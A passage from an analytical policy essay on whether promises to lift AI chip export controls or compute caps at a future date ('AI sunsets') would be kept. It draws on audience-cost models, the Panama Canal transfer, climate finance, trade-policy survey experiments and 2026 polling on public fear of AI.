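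All this depends on voters being able to remove the leader at little cost to themselves. With the same payoffs, they remove the leader only if the cost of doing so is no more than δ/(1 − δ). When δ is 1/11, the limit is 0.1, a tenth of what they gain from one round of cooperation. The strongest version of the result therefore needs a country whose leaders badly want to stay in office and whose voters can remove them at almost no cost.

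McGillivray and Smith expect few real examples, since leaders who foresee the punishment avoid it. They suggest John Major may be one. Support for Britain's Conservatives fell by about 15% after his government left the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in September 1992. Voters could easily blame Major because he had been finance minister when Britain joined.

The theory's one attraction for a waiting state is that foreigners punish whichever leader breaks the promise, so a successor cannot avoid punishment by pointing out that a predecessor made it. But the threat is weak against a second-term president, who is leaving office anyway. It also works only if the waiting states still have cooperation to withdraw, and by the date the restrictions are due to be lifted, they may have very little that the restricting state needs.

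The next president then inherits a restriction that should already have been lifted, but has no record of breaking the promise. In the model, a new leader starts cooperating at once, but in practice the easiest course is to leave the restriction in place. The states waiting for its removal would have to decide whether that is a new breach or a continuation of the old one. If they treat it as a continuation, each president can benefit from the restriction while blaming a predecessor for it.

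McGillivray and Smith leave open whether the responsible party is an individual, a cabinet, a political party or a whole bureaucracy, and they assume for convenience that a removed leader never returns. Their book *Punishing the Prince* (2008) extended the theory to sovereign debt, trade, sanctions and crises. The theory holds only if foreigners attach at least some reputations to leaders rather than to states, and whether they actually do is a separate question.

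### Why a successor may reopen the deal

A new government may renegotiate or abandon an inherited promise rather than simply neglect it. Britain's Conservative government took the country into the European Economic Community in 1973. The Labour Party opposed the terms, promised in its 1974 manifesto to renegotiate them, and obtained concessions after entering government. In South Korea, President Moon Jae-in effectively abandoned the settlement over wartime sexual slavery that his impeached predecessor had made with Japan in 2015.

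Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018), in *Reelection and Renegotiation*, modelled how the prospect of such a successor affects the original agreement. A foreign government wants the home government to take part in some project, such as a trade bloc or a climate treaty, and offers it money or an exemption from some rule in return. The home country then holds an election between a party relatively friendly to the project and one relatively hostile to it. After the election, the project's value to everyone at home rises or falls by a random amount. The winner inherits the old terms, one of the two governments can propose new ones, and the home government decides whether to continue or quit.

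The outcome depends on whether the winner can credibly threaten to quit. If the winner would rather continue on the old terms than stop, the foreign government can safely refuse to pay more. If the winner would rather stop, the foreign government pays more as long as the project is still worth something to the two governments combined, and otherwise the project ends.

In one of their illustrations, the project is worth 2 to the foreign government and −1 to the election winner, before any payment. The inherited payment is 0.5. The random event is equally likely to add any amount between −1.5 and 1.5 to the winner's valuation. The winner therefore keeps the old terms if the event adds more than 0.5, quits if it subtracts more than 1, and gets a better deal in between. The table shows the probability of each outcome, both for this illustration and for two invented cases: a friendlier winner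 who values the project at −0.75, and a hostile winner whose country received the whole payment before the election.

| Winner of the election | Keeps the inherited terms | Gets a better deal | Quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile (−1), payment of 0.5 still to come | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Friendlier (−0.75), payment of 0.5 still to come | 42% | 50% | 8% |
| Hostile (−1), payment already received | 17% | 67% | 17% |

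The hostile winner is no more likely than the friendly one to obtain a better deal, but is twice as likely to quit. The bottom row is the closest to an AI sunset. In the model, the foreign government pays only if the new government carries out the project. Under an AI sunset, the waiting states make their concession first, by accepting years of restrictions, so a successor gets no further reward for lifting them. The chance that the successor honours the original terms falls by half, and in two cases out of three the waiting states have to make a second concession.

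Buisseret and Bernhardt find that if voters choose their government for reasons unrelated to the agreement, the prospect of a successor does not affect whether two governments sign. They sign whenever the project's combined value to them at that moment is positive, because a more generous offer only moves value from one to the other.

The answer changes if voters respond to the deal. A hostile government can extract more from foreigners, but it may also abandon an agreement that voters would rather keep. The better the existing terms, the less voters stand to gain from a hostile government and the more they have to lose. Generous terms therefore improve a friendly government's chances of re-election and reduce a hostile one's. Just before an election, a friendly government may sign an agreement with no immediate joint benefit because doing so helps keep its rival out of office. A hostile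 government may refuse an agreement that would benefit both countries because its success would make it safe for voters to choose the friendlier party.

A waiting state could probably get a friendly president to sign shortly before an election, but it would then be relying on that president's party to win that election and perhaps the next one.

The model contains no audience costs, meaning that nobody loses support just for breaking an agreement. Yet some agreements survive a change of government because the new government still gains from them. A promise can therefore survive even when turnover removes the audience cost of breaking it.

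The model also assumes that politicians care as much as anyone else at home about what happens after they leave office. A real president may care less, and so may be tempted to sign an AI sunset. The president who signs it immediately gets the waiting states' compliance and credit for a diplomatic success, and a successor has to explain to voters why foreigners are about to receive advanced chips.

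If any punishment for breaking the promise will fall on somebody else, a cynical president is as willing to sign as a sincere one, and the waiting states cannot tell from the promise which one they are dealing with. The successor may also gain support by repudiating a rival's deal. In the earlier inequality, turnover can lower *a* and raise *p* at the same time.

### The Panama Canal

The United States gave up the Panama Canal as promised, although this reasoning implies that it would not have. In September 1977 President Jimmy Carter and Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, signed two treaties. One committed the United States to transfer the canal on 31 December 1999, more than 22 years later. The other committed Panama to keep the canal permanently neutral and let the United States defend that neutrality.

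Polls in 1977 generally found more Americans against the treaties than for them, although support rose when the question mentioned the American right to defend the canal. In the spring of 1978 the Senate approved each treaty by 68 votes to 32, one vote more than the required two-thirds. Several senators who had voted in favour lost their seats in 1978 and 1980 after opponents used the vote against them, so if voters punished anybody, they punished politicians for making the promise.

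Ronald Reagan had made opposition to giving up the canal a theme of his 1976 campaign for the Republican nomination. When he became president in 1981, he had almost 19 years to repudiate his rival Jimmy Carter's unpopular agreement before the transfer was due, but he left it in place. George H. W. Bush invaded Panama in December 1989 to remove its ruler, Manuel Noriega, but did not stop the transfer, and he gave protecting the treaties as one reason for the invasion. Bill Clinton, the fourth president involved, completed the transfer on time in December 1999. He did not attend the ceremony that month, and Carter led the American delegation.

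The terms of the treaties explain this record better than fear of the voters does, since Reagan's supporters would hardly have punished him for keeping the canal. The 1903 treaty, which gave the United States control of the Canal Zone in perpetuity, ended when the new treaties took effect in October 1979. After the due date the United States would have had no legal right to run the canal, and staying would have meant occupying part of another country. The transfer also happened in stages, so by 1999 the United States had much less left to withhold. The Canal Zone ceased to exist in 1979, and from 1990 a Panamanian headed the agency that ran the canal.

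Panama could also punish a breach. Riots over the Canal Zone in 1964 had killed more than 20 people, and American officials doubted that they could protect the locks from sabotage if Panamanians turned against them. The canal was also losing military value because the largest American aircraft carriers could not fit through it. In the notation used earlier, *B* was shrinking and *R* was large, so keeping the promise depended little on *A*.

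An AI sunset could copy some of this by setting dated stages and having the restriction lapse unless the parties renewed it. The restricted state could not easily match Panama's leverage, because it cannot sabotage chips it never received. There is also no reason to expect a lead in AI to become less valuable, as the canal did.

A later president can attack a promise even after it has been kept. In his inaugural address in January 2025, Trump complained that Panama had broken its side of the bargain, alleged that China was operating the canal and said the United States was taking it back. Panama's president, José Raúl Mulino, rejected the demand. Retaking the canal would require coercing Panama. A later president could reimpose an export control just by issuing a new rule, though this would not bring back chips already exported.

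## When few voters notice that the date has passed

When an export rule stays in force past its promised end, voters see nothing happen. The Panama Canal handover, by contrast, had a date, a ceremony and a crowd of reporters, so Americans would have heard about it if their government had refused to leave.

To punish a government for missing an AI sunset, a voter has to know that the government made the promise, that the due date has come, and that the restriction is still in place. In the earlier inequality, *n* is the share of voters who know all this. They don't need to have remembered the promise for years, because one news report on the due date could tell them all three facts. So *n* depends partly on memory and partly on whether anybody with an audience brings it up.

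### What voters know about old promises

The 2015 Canadian Election Study asked people about seven promises the Conservatives had made before winning the 2011 election. The government had kept five of them, but it never bought the F-35 fighter jets or passed a law limiting senators' terms. Canada's three main newspapers had published more than 150 articles about each broken promise.

Even so, only 25% of respondents said that the government had broken its promise on the jets, and 33% said so about the Senate. About half were not sure in either case, and 26% thought that the government had kept its promise on the jets. (These figures are for the half of the sample that the survey asked about "promises". It asked the other half about "policy proposals".)

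Respondents also accused the government of breaking promises it had kept. On average, 29% said "broken" about the two broken promises and 16% said it about the five kept ones. A leader deciding whether to keep a promise cares about the difference, because voters who will think it broken either way give no reason to keep it. The gap here is 13 points. It is a rough guide, since the kept promises were not the same as the broken ones, but it suggests how small *n* could be. With the earlier figures of 0.9 for *a* and 12 points for *c*, the audience cost is

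0.13 × 0.9 × 12 ≈ 1.4 points.

Using the full 29% raises it to about 3.1 points. In the earlier invented example, the temptation to break the promise was worth 9.

The survey also made the task easier than it is in real life, because it told people what the promises were. Duval and Pétry point out in *Citizens’ awareness of electoral campaign pledges* that voters need to know which party made which promise in order to reward or punish parties for them. For an AI sunset, voters might have to remember that two presidents later.

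Irish voters seem to have done better. Thomson's *Citizens’ evaluations of the fulfillment of election pledges* (2011) found that the government's actions were the most important influence on whether people thought it had kept its promises, but that other factors often made their judgements harsher than the record deserved. People who expect politicians to break promises may not be much shocked by another broken one.

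### Who would tell them

Opposition parties and journalists are the obvious people to remind voters. In *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, Slantchev (2006) modelled whether voters can learn from either. In his model, the leader and the opposition know whether a policy is good, but voters do not. The leader drops or continues the policy, and the opposition supports or attacks it. If the policy continues, the media report, with some errors, whether it succeeded, and voters then decide whether to keep the leader.

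In a democracy the opposition can say what it likes, and because it wants office, it wants voters to think the leader's policy is bad even when it is good. Voters know this, so they learn nothing from its attacks. The opposition is most informative in partly authoritarian states, where a leader can afford to repress some dissent but not all of it. Voters in democracies have to rely on the media instead. In Slantchev's numerical example, a popular leader in a country with poor media is certain to continue a bad policy, but with very good media the probability is about 5%.

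A simpler calculation shows why. In the model, a leader's chance of re-election equals the probability that voters assign to the policy being good. Suppose voters start at 50% and expect the leader to continue the policy whether it is good or bad, and the media report 90% of good policies as successes. If the media also report 90% of bad policies as failures, a leader who continues a bad policy has, on average, an 18% chance of re-election. If they report only 55% of bad policies as failures, the chance rises to 38%. With no reports, it stays at 50%. Slantchev assumes that the media report a bad policy as a failure more than half the time. That may overstate how often they would report a missed date in an export regulation.

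The opposition is probably more credible here than the model implies. Anyone can check whether a date has passed and a rule is still in force, which is easier than judging whether a policy is good. An opposition leader who cites the treaty and its date is therefore believable whatever their motives. Slantchev allows for something like this, noting that damaging facts which people can verify independently may decide a democratic leader's fate. But Slantchev also expects audience costs to matter mostly "for salient policies of great national importance", and a single clause about foreigners' access to chips may not be one.

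Potter and Baum's *In democracies an effective media and opposition are both needed* (2014) looks for the combined effect of opposition and media in military disputes from 1965 to 1999. If a country's threats are credible, its adversaries should give way more often instead of responding in kind. Potter and Baum measured opposition by the effective number of parties in parliament, and media access by the number of televisions per 1,000 people. Countries with more televisions met with fewer military responses, but only if they also had many parties. Potter and Baum conclude that someone has to expose a leader's missteps and that the public has to be able to hear about them.

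This is discouraging for a promise by the United States, where televisions are common but there are only two major parties. The evidence is indirect, though. Rich European democracies tend to have many parties and many televisions, and their opponents may have backed down for other reasons.

Even if an opposition politician noticed the missed date, few campaigns would want to criticize the president for failing to let foreigners buy advanced chips, especially to voters who fear AI. Chip companies would object to the lost sales, but they can lobby officials privately. The waiting states would protest, and officials and experts who follow policy closely would notice, but few ordinary voters listen to either group.

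The party of the president who signed the agreement is most likely to complain if it is now in opposition. It has a record to defend, as the Democrats did when Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. But the sitting president then comes from the rival party, which lowers *a*. If the signer's party is still in power, *a* is higher, but the opposition never had a stake in the agreement and has less reason to mention it. So *n* and *a* tend to move in opposite directions, and their product may be small whoever is in office.

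### Evidence that broken promises cost votes

There is good evidence that more than a few voters notice broken promises. Schneider and Thomson (2026), in *Promises made, promises kept?*, compared the records of governing parties in 69 elections across 14 countries between 1977 and 2015. Parties that kept all their promises could expect to lose almost no support at the next election, while those that broke 40% could expect to lose about 5 percentage points of the vote, and those that broke every promise about 15.

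The effect was statistically significant only in countries with at least average integration into the world economy. Schneider and Thomson argue that globalization makes it harder to judge a government by the economy, since much of the economy is outside its control, so voters pay more attention to whether it kept its promises.

They also ran an experiment with 1,407 Americans in 2024. Participants read about a state politician who made a promise about tax breaks for large companies and later voted on the issue. On a scale from 0 to 10, the politician's likeability was 6.75 after keeping the promise and 4.37 after breaking it. When participants also read that world economic events had made the promised policy harder to carry out, the figures were 6.65 and 4.81, so the excuse helped only a little. Because the politician had always promised the policy the participant favoured, the drop reflects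 both dislike of the broken promise and disappointment about the policy.

Some voters remember a broken promise for decades. In 2025 Schneider and Thomson's research assistant interviewed 18 French people who had voted for François Mitterrand in 1981. Mitterrand had promised a radical socialist programme but turned to austerity two years later. Of the 18, 11 expressed disappointment with Mitterrand or his government. But they had lived through the tax rises and spending cuts, whereas a missed deadline for lifting AI restrictions would barely affect most voters in the restricting state.

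The election results are also hard to apply to a single clause, because they concern a government's whole record. If a party has made 100 promises, breaking one more raises the broken share by one percentage point. By Schneider and Thomson's estimates, that lowers the party's vote share by about 0.15 percentage points. Breaking a well-known promise would lose more votes than breaking an average one, but an AI sunset may well be less well known than average.

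Research on individual promises finds modest effects at best. Matthieß notes in *Expanding retrospective voting to pledges* that experiments had found voters punishing candidates for broken promises, but earlier studies of real elections, which looked at single economic promises in particular countries, had not found this. CORDIS's *The impact of campaign pledges on voter decision-making* reports a Danish project's estimate that the most salient promises in the 2019 election campaign changed vote choice by 1.1% to 2.1%.

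Telling people about a breach may not be enough either. Bytzek, Dupont and colleagues (2025), in *Do Election Pledges Matter?*, gave some of their 841 participants information about promises the government had broken or kept. This information affected trust only among people who had previously been satisfied with the government or who thought it relevant whether governments keep their promises.

Voters may find it easier to monitor international promises that set a clear target. Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024), in *Do Pledges Bind?*, argue that public emissions targets let voters see at once whether a government is on track. They found that, among about 95,000 American television news segments on climate change from 2009 to 2020, those that mentioned the Paris Agreement were more likely to describe countries as meeting or missing their goals. In an experiment, Americans disapproved of a president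 whose policies fell short of the country's climate pledge, especially when other countries were meeting theirs.

A calendar date is an even clearer benchmark than an emissions target. But Casler and colleagues assume that voters have the relevant information, which is reasonable for emissions because governments, academics and campaign groups publish regular estimates. Waiting states would need somebody to keep a public record of which AI restrictions were due to end and which had ended.

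### Whether missing the date is an event

Journalists mostly report things that happen, so whether voters notice that a date has passed depends largely on what the law does when nobody acts. If a restriction lapses unless the government renews it, a leader who wants to keep it has to act publicly. In April 2024, when Section 702, a part of American surveillance law, was about to expire, the House of Representatives argued about it for days. An amendment requiring warrants for searches of Americans' communications failed on a tied vote, 212 to 212. If the law had been permanent, there would probably have been much less news about it.

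If a restriction lasts until somebody lifts it, the leader can break the promise by doing nothing. In November 2001 President George W. Bush promised to work with Congress to free Russia from the Jackson–Vanik amendment, a 1974 law that made normal trade relations conditional on free emigration. The American government had already found in 1994 that Russia met the condition. Congress did not lift the restriction until December 2012, almost four years after Bush left office. There is little sign that American voters noticed the delay, though it did limited practical harm because Russia received normal tariffs in the meantime.

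A legal default can also prevail over public opinion. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. In a YouGov poll the month before, 87% of registered voters said the United States should accept Russia's offer to keep to the limits for at least another year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) campaigns to reduce nuclear danger and helped commission the poll. But NTI's *Risky Business* reported that public awareness of the treaty's expiry was low. According to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026), Trump called for a new treaty "rather than extend" the old one, and the legal limits ended.

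If an agreement's restrictions lapse by default, public inattention would help the states waiting for them to end, since they would end unless somebody made an effort to extend them.

That protection is weak if a president can renew the restrictions alone. The main American law on exports of civilian goods with military uses expired in August 2001. Bush kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency, and presidents renewed that emergency every year until Congress passed a new law in 2018. The renewals were public but routine. An AI sunset would be safer if any extension required a legislative vote or, better still, the consent of the waiting states.

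### The $100 billion climate promise

Climate finance is probably the closest precedent for a long-dated promise from rich states to poorer ones. In Copenhagen in 2009, developed countries committed to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut their emissions and adapt to climate change. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the official count, put the total at $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021. Developed countries met the target two years late, in 2022, when the total reached $115.9 billion.

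Newspapers never had a moment when they could report that the donors had just broken their promise. The OECD published the 2020 total only in 2022, and even then people disagreed about what counted. Oxfam, which objected to counting loans at their full value, estimated the true value of the 2020 money at no more than $24.5 billion.

Foreign governments did notice. The final text of the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021 expressed "deep regret" that the donors had not met the goal. But there is little sign that voters in the donor countries reacted. Germany and Canada held elections in September 2021, and Australia held one in May 2022. Climate change was a major issue in the German and Australian campaigns, yet the shortfall hardly featured. Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, had said in 2018 that his government would put no more money into the Green Climate Fund, a large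 UN-backed fund for poorer countries, and he won the next election, in 2019.

Perhaps voters knew about the shortfall and were happy to save the money. They would also have struggled to assign blame, because the countries made the promise jointly and did not specify how much each owed. Blame would be easier to assign if one government had promised to lift a specific restriction on a specific day. Still, climate finance had advantages that an AI sunset may lack, including a memorable round number, annual conferences at which poor countries could complain, and many donor-country campaign groups that wanted the money paid.

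### Attention to AI and attention to the clause

AI may be different because it is already an election issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on it before the November 2026 US midterms, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale. If voters keep caring about AI this much, a missed deadline might get more coverage than a shortfall in climate finance did.

But the candidates talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, all of which affect voters' own families. Whether another country can buy advanced chips in 2031 is much more remote. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) also concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The German and Australian elections suggest that voters can care a lot about a subject without paying attention to what their government has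 promised foreigners about it.

Greater interest in AI would probably still raise *n* a little, because more reporters would cover the subject and one of them might be tracking the due date. But if the restriction lasts until somebody lifts it, keeping the promise makes more news than breaking it. A president who keeps it has to issue a new rule, and reporters will write that America is about to let foreign countries have its most advanced chips. The more closely voters follow AI, the more likely they are to hear that the restriction is being lifted, and a president who expects them to dislike the news has a reason to let the date pass quietly.

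## When voters prefer the restrictions to the promise

A voter who learns that the government has kept an AI restriction past its promised end may dislike the breach but be pleased that the restriction remains. In the earlier inequality, the dislike is the consistency effect, *c*, and the pleasure is the policy effect, *p*, which has so far been an invented number.

Experiments on military threats don't help much in estimating how voters' preference for the restrictions affects the audience cost, because respondents in the study by Levy and colleagues hardly cared whether the president intervened. Trade is a better guide because import restrictions, like chip controls, are a technical policy that foreigners want lifted. Some voters feel strongly about them, but many ignore them.

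### A president who breaks a trade agreement

In 2012 Chaudoin recruited about 3,500 Americans through Mechanical Turk, and the main comparison includes 2,128 of them. They read about Arena Inc., an invented American company that makes metal brackets and is losing customers to a cheaper European producer. They all read that some analysts wanted the president to restrict imports to save jobs at Arena. Chaudoin then randomly gave each person one of three arguments against restrictions or no argument. In every version the president restricted the imports, and respondents said whether they approved.

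| Argument against the restrictions | Approval of the president |
|---|---|
| None | 68.8% |
| They violate trade agreements, and Europe would sue at the World Trade Organization | 58.0% |
| Other American companies would have to lay off workers | 67.5% |
| They would have unspecified "adverse consequences" | 64.5% |

Reading that the restrictions broke an agreement lowered approval by 10.8 points, whereas reading that they would put other Americans out of work made almost no difference. This supports the idea of audience costs. But the vague argument also seems to have lowered approval, by 4.3 points. Although that drop is within the margin of error, it suggests that some people react to any objection. Approval was 6.5 points lower with the agreement argument than with the vague one, and that difference is probably a fairer estimate of the effect of the breach itself.

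Chaudoin's respondents never learned who had signed the trade agreements, whereas Tomz's knew that the same president had made and broken the threat. The trade experiment is therefore closer to a president breaking a predecessor's promise. Some penalty remained in that experiment, which is encouraging.

Chaudoin also asked most respondents whether the government should encourage or discourage international trade. The last column below gives the 95% range for the change, calculated from the size of each group.

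| View on trade | Approval, no argument | Approval, told of the breach | Change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protectionist | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 | −16.2 to +3.6 |
| Free trader | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 | −15.2 to +4.8 |
| No view | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 | −28.4 to +0.4 |

Chaudoin concluded that the breach mattered only to people without a view on trade. These figures come from the August 2012 working paper, and Chaudoin drew the same conclusion in the 2014 article.

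The groups are too small to show that protectionists care less about broken agreements than other people do. The protectionist result depends on nine people. Three of the 62 who read no counter-argument withheld their approval, as did six of the 54 who read about the breach. All three ranges include zero, even the one for people with no view. Approval fell 7.7 points more among people with no view than among protectionists, but the standard error of that difference is about 9 points. The result is not significant, so protectionists may not care about broken agreements at all, or may care as much as everyone else.

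The levels of approval are much firmer evidence. Approval of the president was 88.9% among protectionists who knew about the breach, but only 57.6% among free traders who had read nothing about it. People's views on trade explained about 11 times as much of the variation in approval as the argument they had read. If voters who like AI restrictions behave like the protectionists, a president could break the promise openly and keep nearly all of their support.

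This still does not give a value for *p*, because nobody in the experiment read about a president who let the brackets in. Measuring *p* for an AI sunset would require comparing approval of a president who keeps the restriction with approval of one who lifts it.

### Jobs, retaliation and the law

Chaudoin ran two follow-up surveys in July 2012. In one, half of the 468 respondents first answered leading questions about unemployment and cheap foreign labour, which Chaudoin had written to turn them against free trade. News of the breach lowered approval from 70.2% to 60.3% among people who were not asked these questions, but only from 65.8% to 63.4% among those who were.

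Perhaps people who are thinking about jobs think less about promises. But each of the four groups had fewer than 125 people, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The leading questions were also meant to make people keener on import restrictions, and they may not have worked. Among people who did not know about the breach, approval was slightly lower in the group that answered those questions.

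If the result is real, it is bad for states waiting for restrictions to be lifted. A president who wanted to keep a chip restriction would talk about dangerous machines and lost jobs, and would hardly mention the treaty.

In the other follow-up, 470 people read about the same import restrictions. Some read no counter-argument. The rest read that the restrictions violated trade agreements and would have one of three consequences. Approval fell by 10.2 points when the consequence was that America would be going back on its word, by 11.8 when the World Trade Organization's court would rule the restrictions illegal, and by 12.5 when Europe would retaliate against American products. These figures are too close to rank, although Chaudoin puts some weight on retaliation having the largest effect.

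A state's ability to retaliate depends on its leverage. When the United States imposed steel tariffs in 2002, American orange growers and textile manufacturers knew that the European Union would probably target them. A poor country that has gone without advanced chips for ten years may have no such targets. Some of the 10.8 points in the main experiment may reflect fear of retaliation, since respondents read that Europe would sue. The inequality already includes the economic damage from retaliation in *g*, so also counting voters' fear of it in *c* overstates audience costs.

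### Whether a promise can change what voters want

Chaudoin treats voters' policy views as given and asks whether a broken promise can outweigh them. A promise might also change those views. Tingley and Tomz (2019) tested this in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, using the Paris Agreement, which President Trump had said the United States would leave.

In November and December 2018, they asked 2,230 American adults to imagine one of two futures. Either the United States joined the agreement in 2021 and pledged to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 25% within ten years, or it refused to join. Respondents then chose between pairs of policies. Cutting emissions by 25% would raise household energy costs by $32 a month, cutting them by 10% would raise costs by $10, and doing nothing would not raise them.

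| Choice | Support without a pledge | Support with a pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Cut 25% rather than do nothing | 64% | 78% |
| Cut 25% rather than 10% | 36% | 65% |
| Cut 10% rather than do nothing | 74% | 75% |

The pledge raised support among people who were unenthusiastic about the policy as well as those who liked it. Among Republicans, it raised support for the 25% cut over doing nothing from 46% to 66%, and over the 10% cut from 24% to 50%. In a second experiment, the pledge added 14 or 15 points to support for the 25% cut over doing nothing, whether the cut cost households $16 a month or $128. This is the best evidence against Chaudoin's conclusion, and it comes from a much larger sample.

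A similar effect could substantially raise support for honoring an AI sunset. Suppose that 70% of voters with an opinion would keep a chip restriction and 30% would lift it. If the promise shifted 14 points from keeping the restriction to lifting it, 56% would still want to keep it. If the shift were 29 points, as a promise produced in the choice between the larger and smaller emissions cuts, only 41% would.

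There are reasons to expect a smaller effect in practice. Respondents read about the pledge moments before they chose, and the survey labelled each policy as honouring or violating it. People in the other group read that their government had publicly refused to make a pledge, rather than reading nothing about one, and they may have taken the refusal as a sign that the policy was a bad idea. Tingley and Tomz do not try to separate moral discomfort at breaking a promise from worry about the consequences, and some respondents may simply have followed their government's lead.

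The January 2025 survey experiment described earlier fits this last explanation, because news that Trump would probably leave the Paris Agreement weakened support for the agreement. If voters follow whoever is in office, signing an AI sunset would build support for lifting the restriction while the signer governs, but a hostile successor could reverse that support.

Tingley and Tomz also found that people judge a policy by whether it meets the exact target. When the pledge was only 10%, support for the 25% cut over the 10% cut fell from 36% to 28%, because the smaller cut kept the promise. A pledge of 25% did not make people more willing to choose a 10% cut over doing nothing, since both broke the promise.

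A treaty that promises waiting states only a partial lifting of the restrictions may leave voters content to stop there. If it promises to lift everything at once, a president who falls short gains little by lifting half. Several dated stages, each with its own target, would avoid both problems.

### How much voters care about foreigners' gains

The Paris Agreement also differs from a promise to lift AI restrictions because Americans would share the benefits of a more stable climate. When the United States lifts a chip restriction, chip companies gain some sales, but most of the benefit goes abroad.

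Americans give gains to other countries little weight when they judge trade policy. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), Mutz and Kim ran an experiment on a representative sample of Americans, varying which countries gained or lost from a trade policy. Respondents preferred the policies that did most for Americans to those with the largest total gains, and this preference was stronger among those who thought their own nation superior.

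A later study by Mutz and Lee, *How Much Is One American Worth?*, measured this preference by varying the number of jobs gained and lost at home and abroad. For Canadians, about ten jobs gained by foreigners made up for one lost at home. The study found no such ratio for Americans. According to Political Science Now's *Political Scientists Ask How Much Is One American Worth*, they preferred a policy that gained one American job and destroyed 1,000 foreign ones to a policy that lost one American job and gained 1,000 foreign ones.

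Mutz and Lee argue that people favour their own country more when they see trade as a competition. Politicians routinely describe AI as a race, which is a bad sign for states waiting for the restrictions to end. The argument that lifting the restrictions would help poor countries will probably not persuade many American voters, however large the gains. An appeal to America's own credibility would suit these preferences better, because a good reputation abroad benefits Americans.

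### Fear of AI

Voters may want to keep a restriction because they fear the technology or the countries that would get it. Fear of the technology is the main reason to prolong a compute cap, which binds American companies too, while fear of rivals matters more for an export control.

Fear of AI is widespread in the United States. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share who said "too quickly" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

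Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if development slowed. 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down.

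A president who let a compute cap expire would face these voters directly. Their views on exports are less clear, because wanting OpenAI to slow down doesn't show whether they would let a university in Nairobi buy chips. However, Quinnipiac also found that 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Anyone who worries about misuse has a reason to oppose spreading powerful AI, even to friendly countries.

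### Fear of rivals

Americans seem to worry more about losing control of AI than about falling behind in it. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports similar results from a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June. In the survey, 43% thought it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI, 34% thought it somewhat important and 22% thought it mattered little or not at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose one of the top two answers, by 54% to 34%. The age gap was wider, with 56% of people aged 65 and over choosing one of those answers,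 compared with 26% of those under 30.

The age gap matters for a promise due in ten or fifteen years. If today's young adults keep their views as they grow older, the voters of 2040 will care less about American leadership, and *p* will fall. If people become more concerned about national power with age, *p* won't fall. A single survey cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

When pollsters ask about restrictions on rivals, the wording has a large effect. The AI Policy Institute, an American non-profit that advocates stronger oversight of AI, surveyed 1,023 likely voters online on 18 June 2026. Its *Export Control Toplines* (2026) report that 67% chose keeping powerful AI away from "America's enemies" over encouraging innovation, which 21% chose. Similarly, 64% preferred restricting chip sales when national security required it, while 25% preferred helping American companies sell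 more. Few people would say they want to help their country's enemies, so these questions probably overstate how much voters care about the restrictions.

The survey company Verasight asked a plainer question and offered a neutral answer. Its *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025) reports that, of 1,000 adults surveyed on 9–15 April 2025, 40% approved of policies that restrict China's access to critical technologies such as AI, 17% disapproved and 44% did neither. Opinion may have hardened in the 14 months between the two surveys, but wording probably explains much of the difference.

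Verasight's neutral 44% are the most hopeful sign for waiting states, because people without a view had the largest drop in Chaudoin's experiment. Suppose that supporters of the restrictions reacted to a breach as his protectionists did, opponents as his free traders did, and the neutral group as his respondents with no view did. The average loss of approval would be

0.40 × 6.3 + 0.17 × 5.2 + 0.44 × 14.0 ≈ 9.6 points,

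not far below the 10.8 points for his whole sample. But people with weak views are also easy to persuade of the opposite. Even the argument with no content seemed to lower their approval, by 7.6 points, though this could be chance. A president who offered them any reason for keeping the restriction might win them back.

Many voters fear both AI and China's progress in it. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a poll of 2,702 registered voters by the firm Change Research on 3–7 April 2026. Most preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. But in the firm's March 2025 survey, most voters also supported slowing China's AI development. Voters who hold both views could accept a cap on American companies and still object to selling chips to Beijing. A president would disappoint them by letting the cap expire or by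 lifting the export controls, even if the other restriction stayed in place.

### Poorer states and other publics

These polls concern China, "enemies" or AI in general, but most states waiting for the restrictions to be lifted would be neither China nor enemies. The pollsters did not ask whether Kenya or Bangladesh should be able to buy advanced chips after years of complying with a treaty.

The closest evidence is indirect. In Pew's survey, 51% of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7% expected AI to narrow it. People can expect a wider gap without wanting to do anything about it. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation. They favoured coordination by 51% to 49%. Six in ten Democrats supported it, while six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently.

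*p* could be close to zero when the promise is made to a poor country that isn't a rival. That would make the promise much easier to keep, since even a small penalty would outweigh the reward for breaking it. But a president could argue that China would obtain the chips through that country. Voters who had no opinion about exports to Kenya would then judge the promise by their views on China.

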